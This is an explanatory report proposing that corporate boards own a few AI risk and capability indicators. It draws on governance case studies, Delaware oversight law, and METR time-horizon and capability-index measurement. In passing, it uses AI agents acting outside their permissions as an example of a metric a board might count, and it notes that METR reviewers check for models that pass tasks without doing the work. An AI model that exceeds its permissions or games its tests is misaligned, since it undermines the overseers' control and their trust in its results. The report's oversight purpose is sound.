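# Board-owned indicators of AI progress and risk

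## What a board-owned indicator is and how it differs from a management dashboard

A board-owned indicator is a measure that a company's board of directors chooses and defines, and that executives can neither change nor withhold. A small set of these indicators would let directors track how capable AI systems are becoming, and how much risk the company runs with them, using figures that management did not pick. Boards need them most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because executives there both build the systems and report on them. Companies that only use AI have a milder version of the same problem.

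There is no settled literature on "board-owned indicators". The idea draws on corporate law, risk management and the measurement of AI, and this report proposes combining them under that name.

### What boards do and where their information comes from

A company's board has authority over its management and appoints its chief executive. Spencer Stuart (2025), a recruitment firm that surveys the boards of the S&P 500 (about 500 large American companies) every year, says a board's job is to oversee and advise management, guide long-term strategy, plan for the chief executive's succession and oversee risk. The average board in that survey has 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 are independent under stock exchange rules, which broadly means they have no significant tie to the company apart from the board seat. Independent members can judge the chief executive more freely than a subordinate can, but they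 know much less about what happens inside the company.

Independent directors work part-time. They now spend more than 300 hours a year on board work, up from under 250 a decade ago, according to Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*. That is around 15 percent of a 2,000-hour working year, and Sikora doubts it can rise much further before people question whether directors are still independent. S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in Spencer Stuart's 2025 count, or about once every 51 days, down from 8.1 times in 2015. A third of them met five times or fewer, according to Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* (2025), though these counts leave out work done in committees and on calls between meetings. Meetings can also be short. In an extreme case, Davis (2019), in *Closing the Information Gap*, recalls that Nissan's board meetings under Carlos Ghosn lasted 19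 minutes on average.

Before each meeting, directors receive a board pack, which contains the papers they will discuss. Executives sponsor these papers and answer for their content. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026) puts the average pack at 220 pages in 2025 and reports that directors spend about four hours on it, or a little over a minute per page. In the same guidance, 42 percent of respondents say that the materials limit the board's effectiveness. Many of those answers come from a self-assessment tool that organisations choose to fill in, so dissatisfied boards may be over-represented, but the page counts also suggest that the materials are a problem.

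Sharpe (2013), in *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom*, divides the board's dependence on management for information into problems of access, accuracy and assimilation. The chief executive is the board's main source of information and often its only one, the information reflects the preferences of whoever supplies it, and directors lack the time and industry knowledge to digest it. Many managers do not give the board the measures they themselves use to judge the company. Sharpe argues that adding independent directors makes the access problem worse, because outsiders start with less knowledge and rely more on the chief executive. Experience does not always protect directors either. Howard Schultz, who had run Starbucks before serving as its chairman, said "I should have known more" when he admitted to having missed the company's strategic mistakes during his years as chairman.

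AI strains this arrangement further because it changes faster than boards meet. In *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for American directors, Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025) suggest monthly or even fortnightly updates from management. They also warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. More frequent updates don't prevent this if management still decides what goes into them. Boards also seem to discuss AI more than they inspect it. In the survey behind the guide, over 62 percent set aside agenda time for AI, while 21 percent had audited where their own company uses it.

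Some expect AI itself to narrow the gap. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) argues that directors can now run analyses that only management could run before. AI helps directors absorb the information they receive, since a model can read 220 pages in seconds. It helps much less with getting them more information, because executives still choose what goes into the board pack.

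### Indicators, key risk indicators and thresholds

An indicator is a number that people track because it stands in for something harder to observe. Companies have long used two sorts, performance indicators and key risk indicators. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) illustrates the difference with unpaid bills. The amount a company wrote off last quarter is a performance indicator, because the customers have already failed to pay. The latest financial results of its 25 largest customers are a key risk indicator, because they can show that customers are getting into trouble while there is still time to tighten credit. The paper's other example is a chain of family restaurants that tracks petrol prices. When prices rise, families have less to spend on eating out, so the chain shifts its advertising towards cheaper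 meals before sales fall.

A key risk indicator is a measurable sign that a particular risk is rising, paired with a threshold at which someone must act. For example, a company whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) work inside its software might count how many times per month an agent tries to do something outside its permissions. The company might agree beforehand that if the count exceeds ten, the head of security must present a plan within two weeks.

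Beasley and colleagues describe a model in which management does nearly all of this. Executives decide beforehand which levels will trigger action, the managers responsible for each risk propose the indicators, and the board receives updates on the largest risks. They concede that whoever manages a risk day to day is the least objective source of data about it, so they prefer sources at some distance from the business unit. Board ownership goes further by removing the measure from the chief executive's control.

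### Five tests of ownership

An indicator belongs to the board if it passes all of these tests:

1. The board chose the measure.
2. The board fixed its definition, down to what counts and what does not.
3. The figure comes from a source that does not answer to the chief executive.
4. The board set the threshold.
5. Only a recorded decision of the board can change any of these things.

Ordinary practice usually passes one or two of these tests. For example, Sandlin and colleagues recommend measuring the share of AI pilot projects that go on to full use, and offer 15 to 25 percent as a realistic threshold. A board that adopts this measure has chosen a measure and perhaps a threshold. But if the team that runs the pilots also supplies the figure and decides what counts as a pilot, the second and third tests fail, and management can change the number without breaking any rule. Boards are most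 likely to skip the fifth test, because it looks like mere minute-taking. It becomes useful later, when a definition has drifted and nobody can say who, if anyone, agreed to the change.

"Non-management" describes who controls these figures, meaning who extracts them, applies the definition and sends the result to the directors. The raw data will often still come from company systems, because only the company's own logs record what its agents did. Sharpe makes a similar case for giving directors direct access to company databases, since staff create those records in the ordinary course of business and no manager has filtered them before the directors see them. An internal auditor who reports to a board committee can meet the third test, as can an outside evaluator whom the board appoints. An auditor whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive does not meet it, however honest that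 auditor is.

A board's control over its indicator is limited because engineers decide what the logs record. If no system captured an event, it will be missing from even the board's own count.

### The two instruments compared

A management dashboard is a set of figures that executives select and use to run the company and report to the board. The comparison below describes a typical dashboard and a typical board-owned indicator.

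| | Management dashboard | Board-owned indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Run the business and report on it | Check on management and prompt board decisions |
| Who chooses the measures | Executives | The board |
| Source of the figures | The teams that do the work | People who do not answer to the chief executive |
| Number of measures | Often dozens | Roughly five to ten |
| Stability | Changes as the business changes | Fixed until the board records a change |
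| Main audience | Executives, then directors | Directors, with executives seeing the same figures |
| What a bad reading leads to | Management adjusts its operations | A response that the board agreed in advance |

A board needs both its own indicators and management's dashboard. Dashboards are quick to read and rich in detail, and managers can change them freely, which is useful in daily work. Beasley and colleagues show one for an imaginary grocery chain in which thirteen indicators each carry a colour and a trend arrow, with full charts for the two that are off target, so a director can find the trouble in seconds. They also warn that even a good indicator loses its value as a company's strategy and surroundings change, and that managers tend to neglect replacing it. This danger is greater for a fixed set of indicators than for a dashboard, and it is serious in AI, where a test that was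 hard last year may be easy now. Board-owned indicators therefore need regular review. Directors also need the dashboard to help explain changes in the indicators. If the count of unauthorised actions doubles, for example, management's figures on new deployments, products and customers will usually help to explain why.

Most of the information gap between directors and managers may be worth keeping. Board Agenda (2017) carried an argument that accountability depends on the gap, because directors who knew everything managers know would have no important questions left to ask them. On this view, board and management information differ in kind and complement each other. That seems right but incomplete, and it favours a short list of indicators. Directors also need some way to tell a good answer from a bad one, and without figures of their own they have to rely on the person they are questioning.

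### How an honest report can mislead

Sharpe thinks most chief executives are honest and well-intentioned, and attributes biased reporting to the board to ordinary habits of mind. People notice what confirms their expectations, and once they have committed to a course, they overvalue the evidence in its favour. A chief executive does both when putting together a board pack, even while trying to be helpful.

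Choosing which measures to show is the easiest of these effects to quantify. Suppose a company tracks 20 measures of AI safety and none of them truly changes over a quarter, but each moves a little by chance. If the movements are independent and follow a normal bell curve, the best of the 20 will on average appear to improve by 1.87 standard deviations (the usual unit for the size of random variation), the next by 1.41, and the eighth by 0.31. A report of the best eight would therefore show an average improvement of about 0.93 standard deviations, while the twelve left out would show an average decline of about 0.62. If the board had named eight measures in advance, their average change would be zero, give or take about 0.35 standard deviations in a given quarter, with rises and falls equally likely.

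The effect can also hide real decline. If all 20 measures worsened by half a standard deviation, the best eight would still appear to have improved by 0.43 standard deviations. If management picked a new best eight each quarter, it would report a gain of 0.93 each time, or 3.7 over a year in which nothing changed.

Real reports are less extreme. Measures tend to move together, and a correlation of 0.5 between them reduces the false gain to 0.66. Honest executives also don't sort their results from best to worst. They pick the results that seem relevant, and relevance is only weakly correlated with good news. If that correlation is 0.3, the false gain in the original example is 0.28, which is small enough to escape notice and is in the same direction every quarter.

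Redefining a measure can change its result even though the measure stays in the report. In the pilot project example, a company starts 25 pilots and brings 4 into full use, a rate of 16 percent. The next year someone reasonably proposes that the ten shortest trials were experiments rather than pilots. The rate is now 4 out of 15, or 27 percent, which moves the company from the bottom of the recommended range to above the top. Incident counts are just as easy to change this way. If 40 AI agents exceeded their permissions in a year and 6 of them reached an outside system, counting only those 6 cuts the total by 85 percent. The narrower definition may even be better, but directors can judge that only if they see both figures. A board that approves a new definition should therefore ask for the old series to continue next to it for a while.

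Timing misleads directors through delay and through the choice of a starting point for comparisons. If the data for a board pack close two weeks before the meeting, and meetings are 51 days apart, an event on the day after closing can wait about 65 days before it reaches the directors in a regular report. Pantelides's advice to take urgent matters to the board at once is sound, but it leaves an executive to judge what is urgent. Late papers add to the problem, since only 48 percent of organisations always get them to directors five working days ahead. The choice of starting point can reverse a trend. If monthly incidents from January to May run 4, 9, 12, 8 and 6, they have halved since March but risen by half since January. Both statements are true, and a busy author will tend to choose the one that fits the paper's story. The board can remove that choice by fixing the comparison period in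 advance.

The last of the four is merging, which usually produces a single red, amber or green mark. Imagine ten measures that score 1 for green, 2 for amber and 3 for red, with an overall mark of green for any average below 1.5. Nine greens and one red average 1.2, so the overall mark is green even if the red measure tracks agents breaking into other companies' systems. A colour also hides movement within its band, and a count can climb from 20 percent of its threshold to 95 percent without changing colour. The colour also depends on what the measure is compared with. In the scheme that Beasley and colleagues describe, green means on course to meet the plan, and management usually writes the plan, so it can improve the colours by relaxing the plan. Beasley and colleagues caution that a badly designed indicator can create "a false sense of security". One director on the panel in McKinsey's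 *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks* recalled security chiefs presenting cyber risk as a heat map, a grid of coloured squares, and thought that AI had put an end to those days. A board-owned indicator always shows directors the number next to its threshold and earlier values, even when it also has a colour.

### Whether the board ends up running the company

Many directors will object that this draws them into management's work, and the concern is reasonable. KPMG and INSEAD's *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026) states that boards "should not manage AI or replace executive judgment", and a director on the McKinsey panel said much the same. Measures also change behaviour. Once staff know that the board counts unauthorised actions by AI agents, they will work to reduce that count, and perhaps neglect something more important that nobody counts. Close monitoring can also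 damage relations. Sharpe reports that critics of independent boards argue that heavy oversight by outsiders teaches insiders to treat it as a game and look for ways around it.

The board owns the measurement and leaves the operation to management. For the agents, the directors decide whether to have the count, what it includes, who supplies it and at what level they expect a response. Management decides which permissions an agent gets, which engineers fix the fault and which supplier provides the monitoring software. A chief executive who thinks the definition is wrong can argue for a different one, and will often know best, but has to persuade the board openly before the definition changes. The list is kept to seven measures to leave executives plenty of room, because a board that set seventy would in effect be managing the company itself.

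The division between board and management is less clear when an indicator crosses its threshold. If the agreed response is to delay the release of a new model, the board is taking part in an operational decision. Boards already do this for a few large matters, such as major acquisitions, where they make the final decision and leave the negotiating to executives. Delaying a release at a frontier developer can be as large a decision. Directors who want the authority to make it should claim that authority in advance, after hearing from the chief executive about the consequences of a delay.

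## When boards relied on what management told them

At Blue Bell, Boeing, Wells Fargo and OpenAI, directors depended on executives for facts about one of the company's largest risks. Blue Bell, Boeing and Wells Fargo each had an internal figure that the board could have used to spot the problem months or years before the damage became public. OpenAI's case is less clear, but it is the only one of the four that involves a frontier developer.

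The evidence varies in strength. The accounts of Blue Bell and Boeing come from rulings on motions to dismiss, in which judges assume the shareholders' allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a valid claim. The allegations draw heavily on the companies' own minutes and emails, but neither ruling found them to be true. Wells Fargo's independent directors investigated the bank and reported findings, but their own reputations were at stake. The public evidence on OpenAI consists of short official statements and participants' accounts.

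### Blue Bell

Blue Bell makes almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015, the bacterium listeria contaminated its products. Eight people fell ill, three of them died, and the company recalled everything it sold. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a Delaware Supreme Court ruling, describes what a shareholder alleged about the years before the outbreak.

Executives knew about safety problems at the plants. Inspectors had reported faults since 2009, such as condensation dripping into ice cream cartons. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported positive samples from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January 2014. The board met five days after the second report, and its minutes contain no mention of either one.

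The executives who ran the plants told directors about them in general updates on operations, and the news they passed on was good. In April 2014 the head of operations gave the board a favourable report from a Texas environmental agency, and in September he said that a sanitation audit had gone well. The directors first discussed listeria on 25 February 2015, two days after the first recall.

A count of positive listeria tests at each plant would have shown the problem. If the laboratory had sent its results to the directors as well as to management, with a threshold of two positive reports in a row from the same plant, the Oklahoma plant would have crossed it on 24 January 2014, 13 months before the recall. Contamination was an obvious indicator for an ice cream maker to choose even without hindsight, and the laboratory was already running the tests.

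### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) describes what shareholders alleged about the board's part in the crashes.

According to that account, Boeing's analysts concluded that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, then assumed that pilots would react within four. In August 2017 the company learned that an alert for faulty sensor readings, which the approved design required, did not work because of a software problem. At least 80 percent of the 737 MAX aircraft it delivered had this software problem. Safety complaints from staff went to an internal review body that had no link to the directors.

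Boeing's board received a monthly business summary and "competitor dashboard" from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, but neither contained safety information. No board committee had aircraft safety in its charter. After the first crash, Muilenburg took a week to write to the directors, and then told them the fleet was safe. The American aviation regulator had estimated that the MCAS software would cause a fatal crash in the existing fleet every two to three years unless Boeing corrected it, and Boeing had reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. In December the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February it put off any investigation, and the second aircraft crashed two weeks later.

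Three days later, Muilenburg, on his own initiative, added safety metrics to his monthly report. They were lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses, which measure worker safety and have little to do with whether Boeing's aircraft crash. If the board had defined the metrics itself, it would have had to decide which kind of safety it meant.

One indicator the board could have tracked is the share of delivered aircraft on which every safety feature in the approved design works. From August 2017, 14 months before the first crash, it could have shown that most of the new fleet fell short of this standard. Repairing the alert might not have prevented either crash, but it would have drawn directors' attention to the sensor. A standing rule that every estimate of fatal accident risk goes to the board within a day would have helped between the crashes, when the regulator and Boeing each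 had one.

Boeing's director defendants disputed this account in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, objecting that the judge had ruled on a partial record. No trial resolved the dispute, because the parties settled in November 2021 for a payment of $237.5 million to the company and a set of board reforms. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) lists the reforms, including requirements for regular safety reports to the board and at least three directors with relevant expertise.

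### Wells Fargo

Under pressure to meet sales targets, Wells Fargo branch staff sold customers accounts they did not need and opened others without their permission. The bank's independent directors hired a law firm, which held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) gives both the numbers directors heard and the numbers the bank had.

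| Date | What directors learned about dismissals for sales misconduct |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | 230, from an investigation covering 2013 and 2014 |
| May 2016 | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| July 2016 | 483 in the first five months of 2016 |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 from January 2011 to early March 2016 |

When directors heard the figure of 230, the bank's internal investigators had already counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. The board's risk committee had asked for the full total, but the figure it received covered only about one in eleven of these departures. The figure came from a single investigation, which looked only at employees who had changed customers' phone numbers 50 times within three months.

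An early draft of the May 2015 presentation came closer to the truth by disclosing that the division had dismissed about 1 percent of its staff for such violations. Someone removed the figure during a conference call, and none of the participants the lawyers interviewed could remember why. Based on the emails, the lawyers thought the division's own risk officer had most likely called the figure unreliable, with support from the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, even though the head of internal investigations had defended it.

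The other routes to the board did not help much. Papers for the audit committee had mentioned the "gaming" of sales since at least 2002, but often in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, alongside embezzlement and expense fraud. Management first listed sales practices as a noteworthy risk in February 2014, lowered the rating from high to medium a year later, and raised it again in May 2015 after the Los Angeles city attorney sued. Internal audit told directors in February 2015 that the sales controls it had examined were effective, but the auditors did not see it as their job to ask why so many employees were breaking the rules. Even independent reviewers can therefore miss the problem if the board has not told them what to count.

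The dismissal count would have worked as an indicator if the board had set a fixed definition and received the count directly from the investigators. An earlier sign was the share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum, since people rarely fund accounts they did not want. The division itself tracked this share, which fell steadily from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012. If the board had set a threshold of 85 percent, and assuming an even fall, it would have been warned around 2008 or 2009, some five years before sales practices appeared on its list of risks. Customers also leave accounts empty for innocent reasons, so a low rate would have been a reason to ask questions but not proof of misconduct.

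Outsiders judged the board more harshly than its own report did. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, thought the directors had failed to get at the root causes. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, recommended removing all twelve continuing directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017).

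### OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was returning, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

A new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the conclusions but not the full review. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

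Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, gave a fuller account on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. These are one participant's claims, and the published summary of the review does not cover them.

Although no indicator measures candour, OpenAI's directors could have kept a list of every model release and the date safety reviewers approved it, supplied by the reviewers themselves, and compared it with what Altman, the chief executive, told them. The list might just as easily have cleared him as confirmed their doubts. It would also have given them evidence to show employees and investors, who had to trust the board's judgement of his honesty. OpenAI has since given a board committee oversight of safety.

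### The duty of oversight

Many large American companies register in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what the law expects of their directors. The duty of oversight is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that brings important matters to their attention. He also called the claim that directors had failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

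The harm fell on the company, so the claim belongs to it, and its board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must therefore give specific facts, before any trial, showing that the directors cannot judge the matter impartially, usually because most of them would probably be liable themselves.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to show this in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Either the directors set up no reporting system at all, or they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough, which protects directors who tried and failed. Directors who lose can owe damages themselves, because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

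Strine notes that shareholders usually lost such cases because they had to concede that the board had some system, such as a relevant committee or regular reports. Blue Bell's directors argued that they had one too. The company had safety manuals and outside audits, government inspectors visited its plants, and executives briefed the board on operations. The court answered that this described management's efforts and whatever management happened to mention. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company with one product, and the directors had to try to set up reporting on it at board level. The court inferred that they had not tried from these alleged facts:

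- no board committee dealt with food safety;
- no rule required management to report on it;
- the board had no schedule for considering it;
- warnings reached management and do not appear in the board's minutes;
- directors received favourable information but not the reports that contradicted it;
- the minutes contain no sign of regular discussion.

Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, and held that reports that management sends at its own discretion are not enough for a mission-critical risk. This supports much of the case for board-owned indicators, because a board that decides what it must be told, and how often, has the kind of system that Blue Bell lacked.

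The law does not require independent figures, though. Strine stressed that directors have wide discretion in designing the system, and that the court was not judging how well it works. In a 2017 case about coal ash ponds, directors won partly because they had relied on periodic reports from the company's own officers. A standing safety page in management's dashboard might well satisfy a Delaware judge. The argument for going further comes from Wells Fargo, where directors received the wrong number despite having a risk committee and regular reports.

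### How far the duty reaches AI

None of these rulings concerns AI, so applying them to a frontier developer takes some inference. The safety of its models looks as central to such a company as food safety was to Blue Bell. But Strine's wording refers to a company's "central compliance risks", and Delaware judges treat the risk of breaking the law very differently from business risk. In the 2026 Boeing ruling, Zurn quotes an earlier judge's remark that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. That remark came from a 2022 case over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, and that case may be the nearest precedent for AI.

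How far the duty extends therefore depends on what other laws require. If a statute obliges a developer to report serious incidents, a board with no means of hearing about incidents is in much the same position as Blue Bell's. If no law covers a danger, such as a model's growing ability to do AI research, directors could probably ignore it without being liable under Caremark. They would still have good reasons to track it, so they should not rely on the law to decide which AI risks to measure.

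### Whether measuring more creates more liability

Some company lawyers will object that indicators create legal risk for the directors who ask for them. Shareholders can demand a company's records before they sue, and Boeing's shareholders received over 630,000 pages in the first case. A record of 14 unauthorised actions by AI agents, against a threshold of ten, would be the plaintiffs' best evidence, while a board that had never measured such actions could at least claim that it did not know about them.

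Gaps in the records are also dangerous for directors. The main evidence against Blue Bell's directors was what the minutes left out, and in the 2021 Boeing case Zurn found it reasonable to infer that information helpful to the directors did not exist if it was missing from the documents. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded that boards should document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders who ask for it.

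A second Boeing case tested the objection. On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts so that rivets could be repaired, and had neither put the bolts back nor recorded the removal. By then the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Shareholders used this oversight as evidence against the directors. Their complaint devoted 95 pages to reports that directors had received over three years, and they argued that nearly every update on manufacturing risk was a warning that the board had ignored.

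Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She wrote that the shareholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A report counts as a red flag only if it puts directors on notice that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies they consciously disregarded their duty. The danger it points to must also resemble the harm that followed. Reports that staff were wrongly certifying work as complete did not qualify because management was still working on the problem and had not told directors that they needed to act, even though the company's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement" by 2023.

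The same judge let a case proceed against a board that allegedly had no system for monitoring aircraft safety, and dismissed one against a board that received extensive reports. The two rulings are strong evidence against the claim that directors are safer not knowing. They are weaker evidence that the reports made anyone else safer, since directors read about faulty record-keeping for years and the bolts still went missing without a record.

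The reply is also weaker for board-owned indicators than for ordinary reports. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and the reports in that case did not call for the board to act, whereas a crossed threshold does. If an indicator crosses its threshold and the minutes record nothing, shareholders have a much stronger case than the one Zurn dismissed.

Directors can reduce this danger by setting only thresholds they intend to act on, and by recording what they decided and why. Delaware judges presume that a board responded to a warning in good faith, and they do not second-guess the response merely because it failed. A reasoned decision to wait is therefore much easier to defend than no response. Directors who follow legal advice to drop the threshold would lose the feature that makes the indicator useful.

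None of this protects a company from claims outside Delaware's law of directors' duties. In 2024 a federal court in Virginia allowed suits over alleged misstatements about safety at Boeing to go ahead. If a frontier developer tells the public that its safeguards work while its board's own figures show them failing, those figures will help anyone who sues over the statement. The company can avoid that by correcting the statement, which is easier if the directors have seen the figures.

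## Measuring what AI systems can do

The ability of an AI model has no fixed unit of measurement, unlike a positive listeria test, which means much the same thing at every plant and in every year. Developers usually report test scores, but a score of 80 percent means little to someone who has not seen the questions, and the best models soon get nearly everything right. Researchers get around these problems by expressing ability as the length of task a model can complete, or by combining many tests into a single index. A frontier developer's board needs at least one such figure, for the strongest model inside the company as well as for the models it sells. It also needs to know how much of the company's research is now done by AI systems, since that may determine how fast the other figures change.

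### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take such a person two hours. The model itself would usually take less time, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

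METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do tasks, and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours.

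The model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and use other tools. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for attempts in which the model got a passing mark without doing the work. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

The curve has a simple form. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that METR's original fit assumes the logarithm of these odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Rearranging their equation gives

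p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the bracket (t/h) is 1 and the chance is one half. To find the 80 percent horizon, set p(t) to 0.8. Then (t/h)^b must equal 1/0.8 − 1, which is 0.25, so

80 percent horizon = h × 0.25^(1/b)

Figures from early 2026 show how far apart the two horizons can be. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes for the most advanced model of that time, presumably the same one. The second figure is 0.097 times the first, which makes b about 0.59. The formula then gives these chances of success:

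| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

Newer models have longer horizons, but the calculation is the same.

### Why a board should see both horizons

The 50 percent horizon is more relevant to danger, because a criminal using a model, or an agent acting outside its permissions, may need to succeed only once. Staff need more reliability to hand over work without redoing much of it, so the 80 percent horizon is more relevant to delegation.

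The headline 50 percent horizon and the 80 percent horizon can also move separately. If the next model's 50 percent horizon doubled to 24 hours but b fell to 0.46, the 80 percent horizon would stay at 70 minutes. If the 50 percent horizon stayed at 12 hours and b rose to 1, the 80 percent horizon would increase to three hours. Management could honestly report whichever figure had moved, so the board should ask for both from the start.

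Retrying a task helps less than a 50 percent success rate suggests. If each attempt were like a coin toss, five attempts would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time. But when METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent.

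### The results of November 2026

By spring 2026, METR had too few long tasks to determine where the best models began to fail. METR warned that any measured time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable, and Cotra reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on new and harder tasks. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. At the current rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year and by more than a third between two ordinary board meetings. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

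The growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than the headline rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some that are more open-ended. It also reports that the lengths of the longer tasks are estimates. Measuring them would be expensive, since timing four people on a 27-hour task takes over 100 hours of skilled work, and some of those people will fail. The previous set had the same weakness, as METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks in January.

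Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Human working time is a poor measure for tasks where models outperform people, so a board that adopts the time horizon will probably need a supplementary measure within a few years, perhaps sooner.

### What a composite index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known alternative that Nguyen and Fithian discuss. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into one number. Its method, item-response theory, is also a common way to score exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit all the results.

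In the simplest version, the logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty. Suppose some models took both an easy test and a hard one, and researchers estimate from their results that the hard test is 1.25 units more difficult. A model that scores 60 percent on the easy test then has almost exactly the same ability as one that scores 30 percent on the hard test, even if the two models have no test in common. This lets researchers compare models over several years and add harder tests as the old ones become too easy.

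A higher index means a model should do better across the whole collection of tests. In the simple version, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every question. That raises a 5 percent chance to 13 percent, a 50 percent chance to 73 percent, and a 90 percent chance to 96 percent. The same rise can therefore affect some activities much more than others.

The size of a point and the position of zero are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius, so a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80. Points are more useful for comparing rates of progress. If a company's models gained 15 points a year until last October and 30 a year since, their rate of progress on these tests has doubled, provided the collection of tests has not changed in a way that favours newer models.

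An index can hide a large change in one of its parts. A model that became far better only at breaking into computer systems might gain just a point or two on the index. Directors who worry about a particular danger therefore also need a test of that danger.

The time horizon and the index may be more closely related than they look. When Nguyen and Fithian calculated general ability scores from METR's data, without converting them into hours, the rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track general ability on software tasks quite well, even where the exact number of hours is doubtful. It makes sense for a board to use the time horizon as its main measure, because hours are easier to understand than points, and the index as a check on it, because an index covers more kinds of work.

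### Criticisms and replies

METR rejects the use of its chart as a guide to when AI will replace office workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people treat it as one. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and vague goals. The people it times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours and might take an experienced employee much less. METR has also found that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

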